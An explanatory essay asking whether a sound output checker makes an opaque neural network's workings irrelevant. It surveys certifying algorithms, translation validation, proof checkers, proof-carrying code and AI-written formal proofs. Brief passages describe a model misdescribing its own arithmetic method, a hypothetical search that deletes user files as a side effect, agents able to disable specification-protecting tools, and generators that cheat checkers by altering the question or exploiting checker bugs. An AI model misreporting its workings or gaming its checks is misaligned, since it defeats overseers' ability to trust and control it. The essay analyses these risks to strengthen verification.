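# What checking the output leaves open when the generator is an opaque neural network

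## The argument and its four premises

Many computer systems now divide a task between two programs. One, usually a neural network, produces a candidate, such as a mathematical proof, a piece of software, or an engineering design. The other examines the candidate and accepts or rejects it. Proof checkers do this for proofs, and test suites do a weaker version for software. The arrangement appeals to people because they cannot yet look inside a neural network and tell why it produced a particular output, while the checker may be short enough for one person to understand completely.

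A common view is that a reliable checker makes the inside of the network unimportant. Kleppmann (2025) takes this view in *Prediction*, where he expects AI to bring formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) into ordinary software engineering. He says that when language models write the proofs, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force another attempt.

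### One small case

Someone asks a neural network for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8051. The network answers 83 and 97. A second program checks that both numbers are above 1 and that their product is 8051, then accepts the answer. The person now knows that the answer is right, but not how the network found it. It may have tried one divisor after another, used the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7², or reproduced the pair from a page in its training data.

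The *generator* is the system that produces candidate outputs, in this case the network (some writers call it the proposer or prover). The *specification* is the precise statement of what an output must satisfy, such as a > 1, b > 1 and a × b = 8051. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects an output according to the specification. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every correct output when given suitable evidence.

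Soundness matters far more than completeness for what follows. A multiplier that refused all numbers above 90 would reject the pair 83 and 97 but would still be sound, because the person would miss a right answer but never receive a wrong one. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a working verification system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. Philipp openly accepts this trade, writing that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness".

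Some answers can't be checked without extra evidence. If the generator is asked for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8053, the correct answer is that none exist, because 8053 is prime. No single multiplication confirms that. The generator can help by supplying a *witness* (also called a certificate), which is extra evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Any such pair would include a number below 90, so the witness can be a table giving the quotient and remainder of 8053 for every divisor from 2 to 89. A checker that can only multiply, add and compare can then confirm all 88 lines, such as 8053 = 83 × 97 + 2, and that every remainder is above zero and smaller than its divisor. Philipp makes the same point about the automated solvers used in security analyses: anyone can inspect a solution, but a verdict of "unsatisfiable" gives them nothing to inspect unless it comes with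 a certificate.

The *trusted base* is all the software, hardware and definitions that must be right for an acceptance to mean anything. For 8051, it contains the multiplication routine, the processor, the code that reads in the two numbers and displays the verdict, and the specification itself, including the digits of 8051. It does not contain the network. Philipp publishes such a list for his much larger system. The list includes the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle (the small part that decides whether a proof is valid), several compilers, the programs that read input files, and the human review of the specifications. It does not include the AI agents or the solvers.

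### Why people call a neural network opaque

A system is *opaque* when people can record its workings but cannot read them as reasons for what it produces. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that anyone with a neural network can inspect all its weights, the numbers (sometimes billions of them) that training adjusts. People also know the training procedure, which students program as an exercise. But they do not know what rule the trained weights carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to find out.

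Opacity also differs from length. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare neural networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in the 1970s to prove that four colours suffice for any map. That program took more than a month to work through 1,834 cases, too many for a human to survey, but at any moment its programmers could in principle have said which case it had reached and what it was testing. Nobody can do this for a trained network, even when it is adding two small numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59, one path through the network computes a rough size for the answer while a parallel path fixes the last digit. When the model was asked for its method, its answer described carrying the 1. Tracing at this level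 took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, and it captured a fraction of the computation. More methods have been developed since, but Barez and colleagues still find that they explain only a fraction of what models do.

### The argument

The claim that none of this matters, so long as something checks the output, rests on four premises:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The specification covers everything that matters about the output.
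3. The generator affects the world only through accepted outputs.
4. The task has such a checker.

Therefore, the generator's workings are irrelevant.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Soundness means that, for every task x and every possible output y, if the checker accepts y for x, then S(x, y), where S(x, y) means "output y meets the specification for task x". This condition does not depend on where y came from. Premise 2 adds that an output that meets the specification is satisfactory in every respect that matters. If a difference between the insides of two generators mattered to somebody, it would have to affect them through an accepted output, by premise 3, and concern something the specification covers, by premise 2. But the checker has already established that any accepted output meets the specification. Premise 4 ensures that there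 is a check to run.

Premise 2 is stricter than it looks, because the specification is incomplete if two outputs both pass but differ in a way that anyone cares about.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives a formal version of the central step as part of a framework for deciding where AI may contribute to safety-critical engineering. Tan treats the generator as a black box, possibly a random one, and guarantees that any output a sound checker accepts satisfies the approved specification. This guarantee doesn't depend on the generator's reliability, though the time needed to get an answer does. A generator that drew pairs of two-digit numbers at random would find 83 and 97, in either order, only about once in 4,050 draws, but its answer would be just as good as the network's.

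The 8051 case satisfies every premise. The checker is sound because it only multiplies two-digit numbers, a routine that people can get right and confirm by hand. The request was already a formal statement, so the checker tests exactly what the person wanted; Tan observes that the gap between a requirement and its formal version may close in such cases. Because 83 and 97 are both prime, no other pair exists, and the network can choose only the order in which it lists them. While it computes, the network changes only its own working memory, and then it returns two numbers. Finally, the task has a checker, which was run on the network's answer.

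### Breaking one premise at a time

Suppose the multiplier is faulty and, to save time, compares only remainders on division by 9. The number 8051 leaves 5. The factors 83 and 97 leave 2 and 7, whose product, 14, also leaves 5, so the checker accepts them. But it also accepts 83 and 79, whose product is 6557, because swapping the digits of a number never changes its remainder on division by 9. Partial checks like this have a long history. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) finds one for multiplication in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. They do catch slips, but this one is not sound. About 7 in 100 randomly picked pairs would pass, but if a network's only fault were to swap the digits of a factor, every one of its mistakes would pass. How far an acceptance can be trusted therefore depends again on what kind of mistakes the network makes, which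 is a fact about its workings.

The next case restores the multiplier but leaves one of the user's wishes out of the specification. An organiser has 8,052 seats to arrange in equal rows and asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8052. The network answers 2 and 4026. The checker correctly accepts this, but at half a metre a seat, the two rows would each be about two kilometres long. The organiser would have welcomed something like 66 rows of 122, but did not specify that. Eleven pairs meet the specification, and the network's workings determine which one the organiser gets. Kleppmann concedes the general point that once machines write the proofs, the hard part becomes making sure they prove the properties people cared about.

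Premise 3 fails if the network may run code while it searches. Suppose that, to factor 8051, it writes a program that runs out of disk space, deletes the user's photographs to make room, and then finds 83 and 97. The checker correctly accepts this answer. If the program had returned 83 and 79, a sound checker would have rejected the pair, but the photographs would still be gone. The deletion is a *side effect*, which is any change the search makes outside its own working memory, whether or not the checker accepts its output. A side effect can also damage the checker, since a program that can delete files may be able to overwrite the checker too. Philipp admits a similar limit in his own system, where the tools that protect the specifications run under the same operating-system account as the AI agents and would not stop an agent that deliberately disabled them.

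Finally, premise 4 requires a checker that is sound for a specification covering what matters, and nobody knows how to write one for advice, such as whether to leave a job. A program that accepts any reply under 200 words that mentions both staying and going would be easy to write and could be perfectly sound for its specification, but nobody would take its acceptance as a sign of good advice. Writing an adequate checker is hard partly because people disagree about what good advice is. Tan allows for requirements on which competent experts may legitimately differ, and leaves the decision to an authorised person when no other mechanism is available. The guarantee is then weaker, because it establishes only that an authorised person accepted the output, which may still be wrong.

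### Two readings of "irrelevant"

The conclusion could mean that the generator's workings are irrelevant to whether this output meets the specification (the correctness reading) or to whether the system is safe to use (the safety reading). The correctness reading needs only a sound checker for the specification in hand, while the safety reading needs all four premises. The correctness reading holds even for the absurd hall, because 2 × 4026 is 8052, and for the lost photographs.

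Duede and Davey defend a careful form of the correctness reading. They argue that a person can come to know a theorem from a proof that an opaque network wrote and no human could read through, provided that a transparent proof checker has checked every step. The knowledge then rests on the checker. In his earlier paper, Duede calls a network's opacity "epistemically irrelevant" where scientists justify a finding by means that do not depend on the network. Both claims concern what people are entitled to believe about a result.

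*Provably safe systems* (2023) pursues the safety reading. It proposes requiring even inscrutable AI systems to supply proofs that the actions they recommend are safe. It argues that people could validate these proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", that is, without knowing whether an artificial general intelligence has the aims its makers intended. The proposal tries to merge the two readings by making safety itself the thing specified. This plan is coherent, but it depends heavily on premises 2 and 3. The definition of a safe action must leave out nothing that matters, and the machine must be able to take only actions that have passed the check.

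Most of the dispute comes from the difference between these readings. Defenders of the correctness reading and critics of the safety reading can agree about both the multiplication and the deleted photographs. Tan's guarantee states the correctness reading as firmly as any, but Tan does not infer from it that the engineered system is safe. If an earlier step passes wrong stress values to a compliance check, the check can run correctly on those values without establishing anything about whether the structure will hold.

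## Certifying algorithms, translation validation and small proof checkers

Programmers began checking outputs, instead of the programs that produced them, long before neural networks wrote code or proofs, because ordinary software is also hard to trust. A compiler or graph library can have many thousands of lines that few of its users will ever read, and a proof that the underlying method is correct does not show that the code implements it correctly. Algorithm designers, compiler writers and logicians each found a way to trust an answer without trusting the program that gave it.

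### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* returns a witness with every answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, know of more than a hundred, including ones for the usual problems of an introductory algorithms course. The user supplies an input x, the program returns an output y and a witness w, and the checker tests a condition W(x, y, w). The condition must have the *witness property*:

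If x is a legal input and W(x, y, w) holds, then y is a correct output for x.

In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah writes this as φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y), where φ(x) means the input is legal and ψ(x, y) means the output is correct.

A witness guarantees a correct answer only if the input is legal. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. If the number is absent, the witness is a pair of neighbours in the list, one smaller than the number and one larger. A search for 7 in the unsorted list 2, 9, 7 stops at 2 and 9 and reports that 7 is absent. The witness passes the test, but the answer is wrong because the list was not a legal input.

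McConnell and colleagues add two requirements that they admit they can't make mathematically exact. The first is that the condition W must be easy to test. Otherwise W could simply be "y is correct", and the checker would have to solve the original problem. The second is that the witness property must be easy to prove. Otherwise a program could output a full record of its own computation as the witness. Anyone could replay the record, but it would establish the answer only if the program was correct, which is what the user wanted to check.

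**A greatest common divisor.** A program reports that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, and supplies the numbers −9 and 47 as its witness. The checker confirms that 2 divides both 240 and 46, and that

−9 · 240 + 47 · 46 = −2160 + 2162 = 2.

Any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides every sum of their multiples. Since 2 is such a sum, no common divisor can be larger than 2. A program that wrongly answered 1 could not produce a witness, because every sum of multiples of 240 and 46 is even.

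The program finds −9 and 47 with an extended form of Euclid's algorithm. It divides 240 by 46, then 46 by the remainder, and so on, which gives the remainders 10, 6, 4 and 2. It also records how to build each remainder from the two original numbers: 10 = 240 − 5 · 46, then 6 = −4 · 240 + 21 · 46, then 4 = 5 · 240 − 26 · 46, and finally 2 = −9 · 240 + 47 · 46, which the checker can verify without the earlier steps.

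A *graph* is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). It is *bipartite* if each vertex can be coloured red or blue so that every edge has one red end and one blue end. An ordinary program that tests for this returns only yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring, and the checker tests each edge in turn. If the answer is no, the witness is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. In a loop through five vertices a, b, c, d and e, if a is red, then b must be blue, c red, d blue and e red. But e is also joined to a, so a would have to be blue.

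The program can find either witness with one procedure. It colours some vertex red, that vertex's neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, and records the neighbour from which it reached each vertex. If an edge has two ends of the same colour, the program follows the records back from both ends until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge form an odd cycle.

To trust an answer of "not bipartite", the user needs to know only that a graph with an odd cycle has no two-colouring, not the harder theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle. If that theorem were false, the program would sometimes return nothing, but the checker would still reject any wrong answer.

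**A linear programme.** A *linear programme* asks for the largest or smallest value of a sum such as 3x + 2y within limits of the same simple kind. In this one, the task is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 3

A solver returns a maximum of 11, at x = 3 and y = 1. The checker confirms that these values satisfy all the limits and that 3 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 11, so 11 is attainable. To show that no other point does better, the solver also supplies a multiplier for each limit, here 2, 0 and 1. Twice the first limit is 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the third, x ≤ 3, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, which every permitted point must satisfy. The checker must also confirm that no multiplier is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

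The multipliers solve a second linear programme, the *dual*, which is to find the lowest upper bound that can be proved in this way. McConnell and colleagues note that mathematicians have known since the 1950s that if solutions to the two programmes have equal values, they prove each other optimal. The check is needed because solvers can return wrong answers. When McConnell and colleagues used version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics program, to find the smallest x such that x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2. A certifying solver would have reported that no such x exists and proved it by subtracting one equation from the other to get 0 = 1.

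### The planarity bug, and who checks the checker

A bug made the idea a design rule for LEDA, a large library of programs for graphs and geometry that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher were building. In 1991 the library gained a test for *planarity*, meaning whether a graph can be drawn without any edges crossing. The test used a method that was well known to be correct, and the team tried it on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the mistake. McConnell and colleagues, who tell the story, also blame users' habit at the time of accepting the answer "non-planar" without evidence, partly because they knew that the method behind it was sound.

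Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that its users can easily check. For a non-planar graph, the justification comes from Kazimierz Kuratowski's theorem that every such graph contains one of two small patterns, K5 or K3,3, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. K5 has five vertices, all joined to one another. K3,3 has two groups of three vertices, with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other.

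Again the user needs only the easy half of the theorem, that nobody can draw either pattern without a crossing. In any connected drawing without crossings, vertices plus regions, counting the outside as a region, equals edges plus 2. K5 has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so it would need 7 regions. But each region has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two regions, so 10 edges can form at most 6 regions.

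Fast methods for finding these patterns already existed, but Mehlhorn and Näher thought them too complicated to program. They first used a crude method that goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal leaves the graph non-planar. The remaining edges form the pattern. This method runs the planarity test for every edge, so a bug in the test could ruin the witness, but the checker would then reject it. They later replaced it with a fast method of their own. The finished planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and the two checkers, one for each answer, total 130 lines.

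Those 130 lines must themselves be correct. In the talk *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn (2014) recalls saying until 2011 that the checkers were right "because they are so simple". That was too optimistic, as another LEDA checker shows. Alkassar and colleagues describe its problem as that of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible without booking anyone twice. The witness labels each client with a whole number, so that every possible couple either includes someone labelled 1 or consists of two people who share a label of 2 or more. Each person labelled 1 can go on at most one date, and people who share a higher label can form only a limited number of couples among themselves; five people, for example, can form at most two. The labels therefore limit the total number of dates, and a list of dates that reaches this limit is the best possible.

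The published version of this checker did not test whether anyone was booked twice. Suppose there are three clients, Ann, Ben and Carl, and only Ben is a possible match for the other two. At most one date is possible, but a faulty program could list both of Ben's possible dates, label Ann and Ben 1, and label Carl 0. The ceiling is then 2, which matches the number of dates listed, so this checker would accept the list.

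Alkassar and colleagues closed the gap and then proved the checker correct. They used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, to prove that it accepts exactly the lists and labels that meet the stated conditions. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they proved that these conditions guarantee a maximum. A further proof connected the arrays in memory with the mathematical graphs in the theorem. Rizkallah later verified a checker for shortest paths entirely inside Isabelle/HOL, which removed the need to trust the transfer from one tool to the other. The program and proof together took about 450 lines. After such a proof, the user mainly has to trust the kernel of a proof assistant that many other people use.

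### Translation validation

A compiler translates the source code people write into target code a processor can run. It also rearranges the code to make it faster, and a mistake in that step can break a program whose source code is correct. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each run of the compiler instead of proving the compiler correct once. They argued that such a proof discourages improvements, because even a small revision means redoing it. A validator compares the source code with the target code after each run, so developers can change the compiler freely.

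Their validator has two parts. An analyser compares the source and target and produces either a detailed proof that the target implements the source or a case in which the two behave differently. A very simple proof checker then checks the proof and gives the final approval. The analyser is thus a generator too, and the proof checker should catch any mistake in its reasoning.

In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to GCC, a C compiler in everyday use. The central device is a *simulation relation*, a table in which each row names a point in the source program, a point in the target program, and the equations that should hold between their variables when both programs have reached those points. The following code, simplified from Necula's example, fills an array `a` with the values g·i + 3.

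```
Source                     Target
i = 0                      r = 0;  v = 3
while i < n:               while r < n:
    a[i] = g*i + 3             a[r] = v
    i = i + 1                  r = r + 1;  v = v + g
return i                   return r
```

The compiler has replaced the multiplication inside the loop with an addition, which is usually cheaper. The two programs begin with the same n, the same g and the same memory contents, and the simulation relation has two rows:

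| Row | Point in source | Point in target | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | none |
| 2 | loop test | loop test | i = r and g·i + 3 = v |

The validator takes each row in turn, assumes its equations, and follows both programs until they reach another row or return.

From row 1, the source sets i to 0 and the target sets r to 0 and v to 3. Both are now at the loop test, so the equations of row 2 must hold. They do, because 0 = 0 and g · 0 + 3 = 3.

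From row 2, the programs can go two ways. Since i = r, the tests i < n and r < n always give the same result, so the programs leave the loop together or stay in it together. If they leave, they return equal values. If they stay, they write to the same place in the array, and they write the same value because g·i + 3 = v. Afterwards i has become i + 1, r has become r + 1, and v has become v + g. The validator must now show that row 2 holds for the new values. The counters are still equal, and

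v + g = g·i + 3 + g = g·(i + 1) + 3.

The equations therefore hold before the first iteration of the loop, and every iteration preserves them, so the programs agree however large n is. If the compiler had wrongly started v at 0, the check from row 1 would have failed, because 3 does not equal 0.

This argument assumes that writing to the array never changes g. Necula's validator takes this assumption from the compiler, and Necula notes that it could be false, since nothing checks that i stays within the array. A validator can't catch a mistake that it shares with the compiler. It also compares only what its definition of equivalence includes, which here is the sequence of function calls and returns and the state of memory at each. It would not detect new code that leaks a secret through its running time.

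A compiler could supply the simulation relation as a witness, but Necula wanted to leave GCC unchanged, so his validator guesses the relation by comparing the code before and after each stage of compilation. It worked on large real programs, including GCC itself and the Linux kernel, and it isolated a known bug in one version of GCC. Compilation took about four times as long. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so some correct translations raise false alarms. These were rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about one compiled function in ten. A false alarm wastes a programmer's time, but it doesn't cause the validator to accept an incorrect translation.

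A compiler that has been proved correct can also use validators. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presents CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C that he wrote and proved correct with the proof assistant Coq. According to Fasse (2021), CompCert's developers can either write an optimisation in Coq's own language and prove it correct directly, or let an untrusted program perform it and prove only that a validator catches the program's errors.

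*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, by Rideau and Leroy, takes the second route for register allocation, the step that decides which of the processor's few fast storage slots, called registers, will hold each variable. Allocating registers well is hard, and compilers use complicated heuristics to do it. The validator works backwards through the code and collects equations between variables and registers. Suppose the source computes c = a + b and returns c, while the target adds registers r1 and r2, puts the sum in r1 and returns that. At the return, c must equal r1, so before the addition a must equal r1 and b must equal r2. The validator checks these equations against where a and b actually are when the function starts. If the allocator had put a and b in the same register, the equations would have conflicted. Rideau and Leroy proved in Coq that the validator is sound, and the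 proof still holds if someone replaces the allocator with a completely different one.

### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF architecture

Mathematicians faced the same problem when they began writing proofs for computers to check. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a language in which a person could write a proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. The program only had to apply a few fixed rules, so it could be short even when the proofs were long.

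This became a standard for judging later systems. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) quotes the usual wording, by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". To do so, it must store the full low-level proof, not just the script the user typed. A script may contain a command such as "simplify this", which starts a long search, while the low-level proof records every application of a logical rule that the search found. Coq stores such proofs, so someone who distrusts its developers can write a separate checker, run the stored proof through it, and then have to trust only that checker and the logic.

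Full proofs take up a lot of memory. This was a serious obstacle in 1972, when Robin Milner was working on a proof assistant called LCF at Stanford, on a machine with little more than a megabyte that dozens of researchers shared. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner found a way to discard the proof steps. The system has a type of data called "theorem", and the programming language allows only a few functions to create data of that type. Each function carries out one rule of logic. One of them takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". If its inputs do not fit this pattern, it returns no theorem. Users can write search programs as complicated as they like, but those programs can produce a theorem only by calling these functions.

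Isabelle/HOL uses the LCF design, which itself leaves no record for another program to check, so its users must trust the kernel that contains the rule functions. The two designs require trust in different components, but in both, checking a proof doesn't depend on how it was found. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, stresses that a reader can check a proof without understanding any of the search methods that produced it. The proof checker must be easier to understand than the proofs, though, and this was not always so. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote the early prover NQTHM, that for years a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs it had checked than to read the program, because the program was longer.

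Pollack separates two questions about a machine-checked proof. A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?" by checking that every step follows the rules. Answering "What theorem is it?" requires judging whether the formal statement means what its author claims, and only a person can do that. The person does not have to read the whole proof, but must read the statement, any assumptions left open, and all the definitions on which the statement depends. The software that displays these must also be correct, because the checker works on an internal structure rather than the text people read. If the two do not match, the reader may approve one statement while the machine has checked another.

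### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee used proof checking as a defence against untrusted software. In *proof-carrying code*, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe to run. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, and the check does not depend on who wrote either.

The security of this arrangement depends on the checker, so Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, investigated how small a useful checker could be. Theirs checks that a program for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. They describe each instruction by how it changes the registers and memory. They leave out forbidden steps, so a machine about to take one has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

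The trusted text is 2,668 lines long. The checking program, written in C, takes up 803 lines, and the other 1,865 define the rules of logic and arithmetic, the behaviour of the processor and the meaning of "safe". Appel and colleagues compare this with the Java virtual machines of the time, which also ran programs from untrusted sources and required users to trust between 50,000 and 200,000 lines. The small checker checked the steps of a 287,285-line proof in about ten seconds.

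More than two thirds of what users must trust is therefore specification. Appel and colleagues write, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," and they regard the specification as the harder part to check. They could run a proof through a second checker, but they had no independent version of the definitions.

*Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) shows that a smaller checker can require much larger proofs. Necula's later system needed about 26,000 lines of trusted code, but its witnesses were only about an eighth of the size of the program. Appel's design had a smaller checker but could need proofs a thousand times as large as the program. Necula's system saved space by building in several hundred lines of rules about data types, which its users had to accept without proof. Other researchers then found that one such rule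 in SpecialJ, a version of the system for Java, was unsound.

Wu and colleagues combined the two designs. The supplier first sends a set of rules, with a proof that each is sound. Once the checker accepts these proofs, it can apply the rules to any number of programs, each with a short witness. This added only 366 lines to the trusted text.

### Hostile generators

The witness property, like soundness in general, does not depend on which program produced the output. The same is true of validated compilations and checked proofs. McConnell and colleagues point out that certifying programs therefore resist tampering. If an attacker alters the program, either the checker rejects the result or the user still receives a correct answer. Mehlhorn adds that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker. People who use an opaque neural network are in much the same position as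 that company's customers, so the guarantee covers them too.

Hostile generators call for extra care because they can cheat, for example by changing the question. If a checker for a sorting program tests only whether the output is in order, the list 1, 2, 3 will pass whatever the input was. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. McConnell and colleagues advise keeping a private copy of the input that the program cannot alter. In proof-carrying code, the supplier must not be able to choose the theorem or add rules to the logic, since a single bad rule could make anything provable.

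An attacker can also look for bugs in the checker. Pollack considered it unlikely that a fault in the underlying computer system would make a proof checker accept a bad proof, and not believable that independent systems would make the same mistake. Appel and colleagues reply that this argument is reasonable for accidents but not for security, where an opponent may have studied the checker and the compiler that built it and can design a proof to exploit a flaw. Their checker therefore calls no library code and compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a patient person to read.

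They had also used Twelf, a much larger proof system, for several years. They had found bugs in it but had never seen it accept an invalid proof, though they add that they had never attacked it on purpose. Their experience is good evidence about mistakes in honest work, but much weaker evidence about a generator that searches for whatever the checker will accept.

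## The case that a sound checker makes the generator's workings irrelevant

Supporters of this argument do not assume that neural networks are honest. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, told the paper's online readers, "We don't depend on trustable AIs!" He argued that if an untrusted AI has to prove that its designs and software are safe, people can use them "without concern for the properties of the AI which generated them".

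His example was Metamath, a system in which every proof step is a substitution. A step takes an axiom or an earlier theorem and replaces its variables with other expressions. The checker then compares the result, symbol by symbol, with the formula the step was supposed to produce. The rules are so simple that a checker takes only 350 lines of Python, and it can verify all 40,000 theorems in the Metamath library in a few seconds.

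Omohundro thought it a mistake to rely on AI models behaving well, because groups with very different intentions release them and some people work to strip out their safety features. He pointed out that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a falsehood.

Kleppmann reaches the same view by considering the cost of proving software correct. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a working day for each line of code. For most software, a proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. A language model could change this, because its failed attempts at a proof would not take up an expert's time. Kleppmann would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code with "artisanal bugs", and he expects programmers to stop reading the code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler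 produces.

Tegmark wants to keep the network out of the finished product. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he proposes that a person write the specification and an AI write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. He calls this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", where people ask for a program in plain English and may get one with bugs. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to steer a rocket, people would ask him to write the method as code and would then verify the code, rather than send him up to steer the rocket.

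This partly meets premise 3, since the network is no longer used once the program is finished. But it helps only with knowledge that someone can write as a program. Tegmark conjectures that this share of a network's knowledge grows as the network becomes more intelligent, but his talk gives no evidence for that.

### How often vericoding works

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications drawn from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them between three verification languages. In each task, the model receives a specification and has to write the program and the proof.

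One task is to add two binary numbers of any length. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s, with the lowest digit first. The empty list has the value 0, and a digit x followed by a list L has the value x + 2 · value(L), so the list 1, 1 has the value 3. The program must return a list of 0s and 1s such that

value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

The choice of method is up to the model. It might use the one children learn at school, which starts at the lowest digit and carries. Given digits a and b and a carry c, the program writes a digit d and passes on a new carry c′, so that a + b + c = d + 2c′. If the remaining digits have the values A and B, then

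(a + 2A) + (b + 2B) + c = d + 2(A + B + c′).

The sum in the last bracket is the same problem with one digit fewer. So if the program is right for shorter lists, it is right for this one. Once the model writes this argument in a form the checker accepts, the result holds for lists of every length, whereas tests could cover only some of them.

Before running the checker, Bursuc and colleagues screened each answer for known tricks, such as a command that tells the checker to assume the result. They also stopped the models from altering the specification. If an answer failed, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. The success rates differed widely between languages:

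| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automated solver, so the model mainly has to supply hints, while in Lean it has to direct the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen more Lean proofs about mathematics than about programs. The rates are higher in Dafny and Verus, but trusting a proof they accept means trusting the solver, a far larger program than Lean's kernel.

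Tegmark gives the combined figures in his talk, which is fair here because a user can run all nine models and keep whatever passes, without knowing which of them is reliable. The combined figures are less suitable for measuring progress. Tegmark says that success at an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, rose from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 96% combines the results of several models, while the 68% came from one. The best single model reached 89%.

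All these models date from 2025, and proof-writing has improved quickly since then. Bursuc and colleagues cite a system that in August 2025 had solved just over half of PutnamBench, a set of university-level mathematics competition problems. By May 2026, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) could cite 99.4% for Aleph, a prover from Logical Intelligence. Gains in mathematics don't translate directly into a vericoding rate, but the 2025 table is a poor guide to what models can do now.

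### Proofs that nobody has read

In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took other people months to verify.

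Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones, has real part ½, and it is closely linked to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers have accepted it. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than sixteen years.

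This proof is the best example of a generator's workings being irrelevant to correctness. Nobody can yet explain why the proof works, let alone how the network found it. People still know that the hypothesis is true, because they can read the short formal statement and the definitions it relies on, and the checkers have verified the rest.

### What one library proof establishes

Most software has no specification as clear as the statement of a famous theorem. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem therefore started from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part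 of the library. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a formal property of the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq (the current name of Coq) checked it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the terms. For one entry point, the theorem amounts to this:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

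The proof covers every possible input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny share of them.

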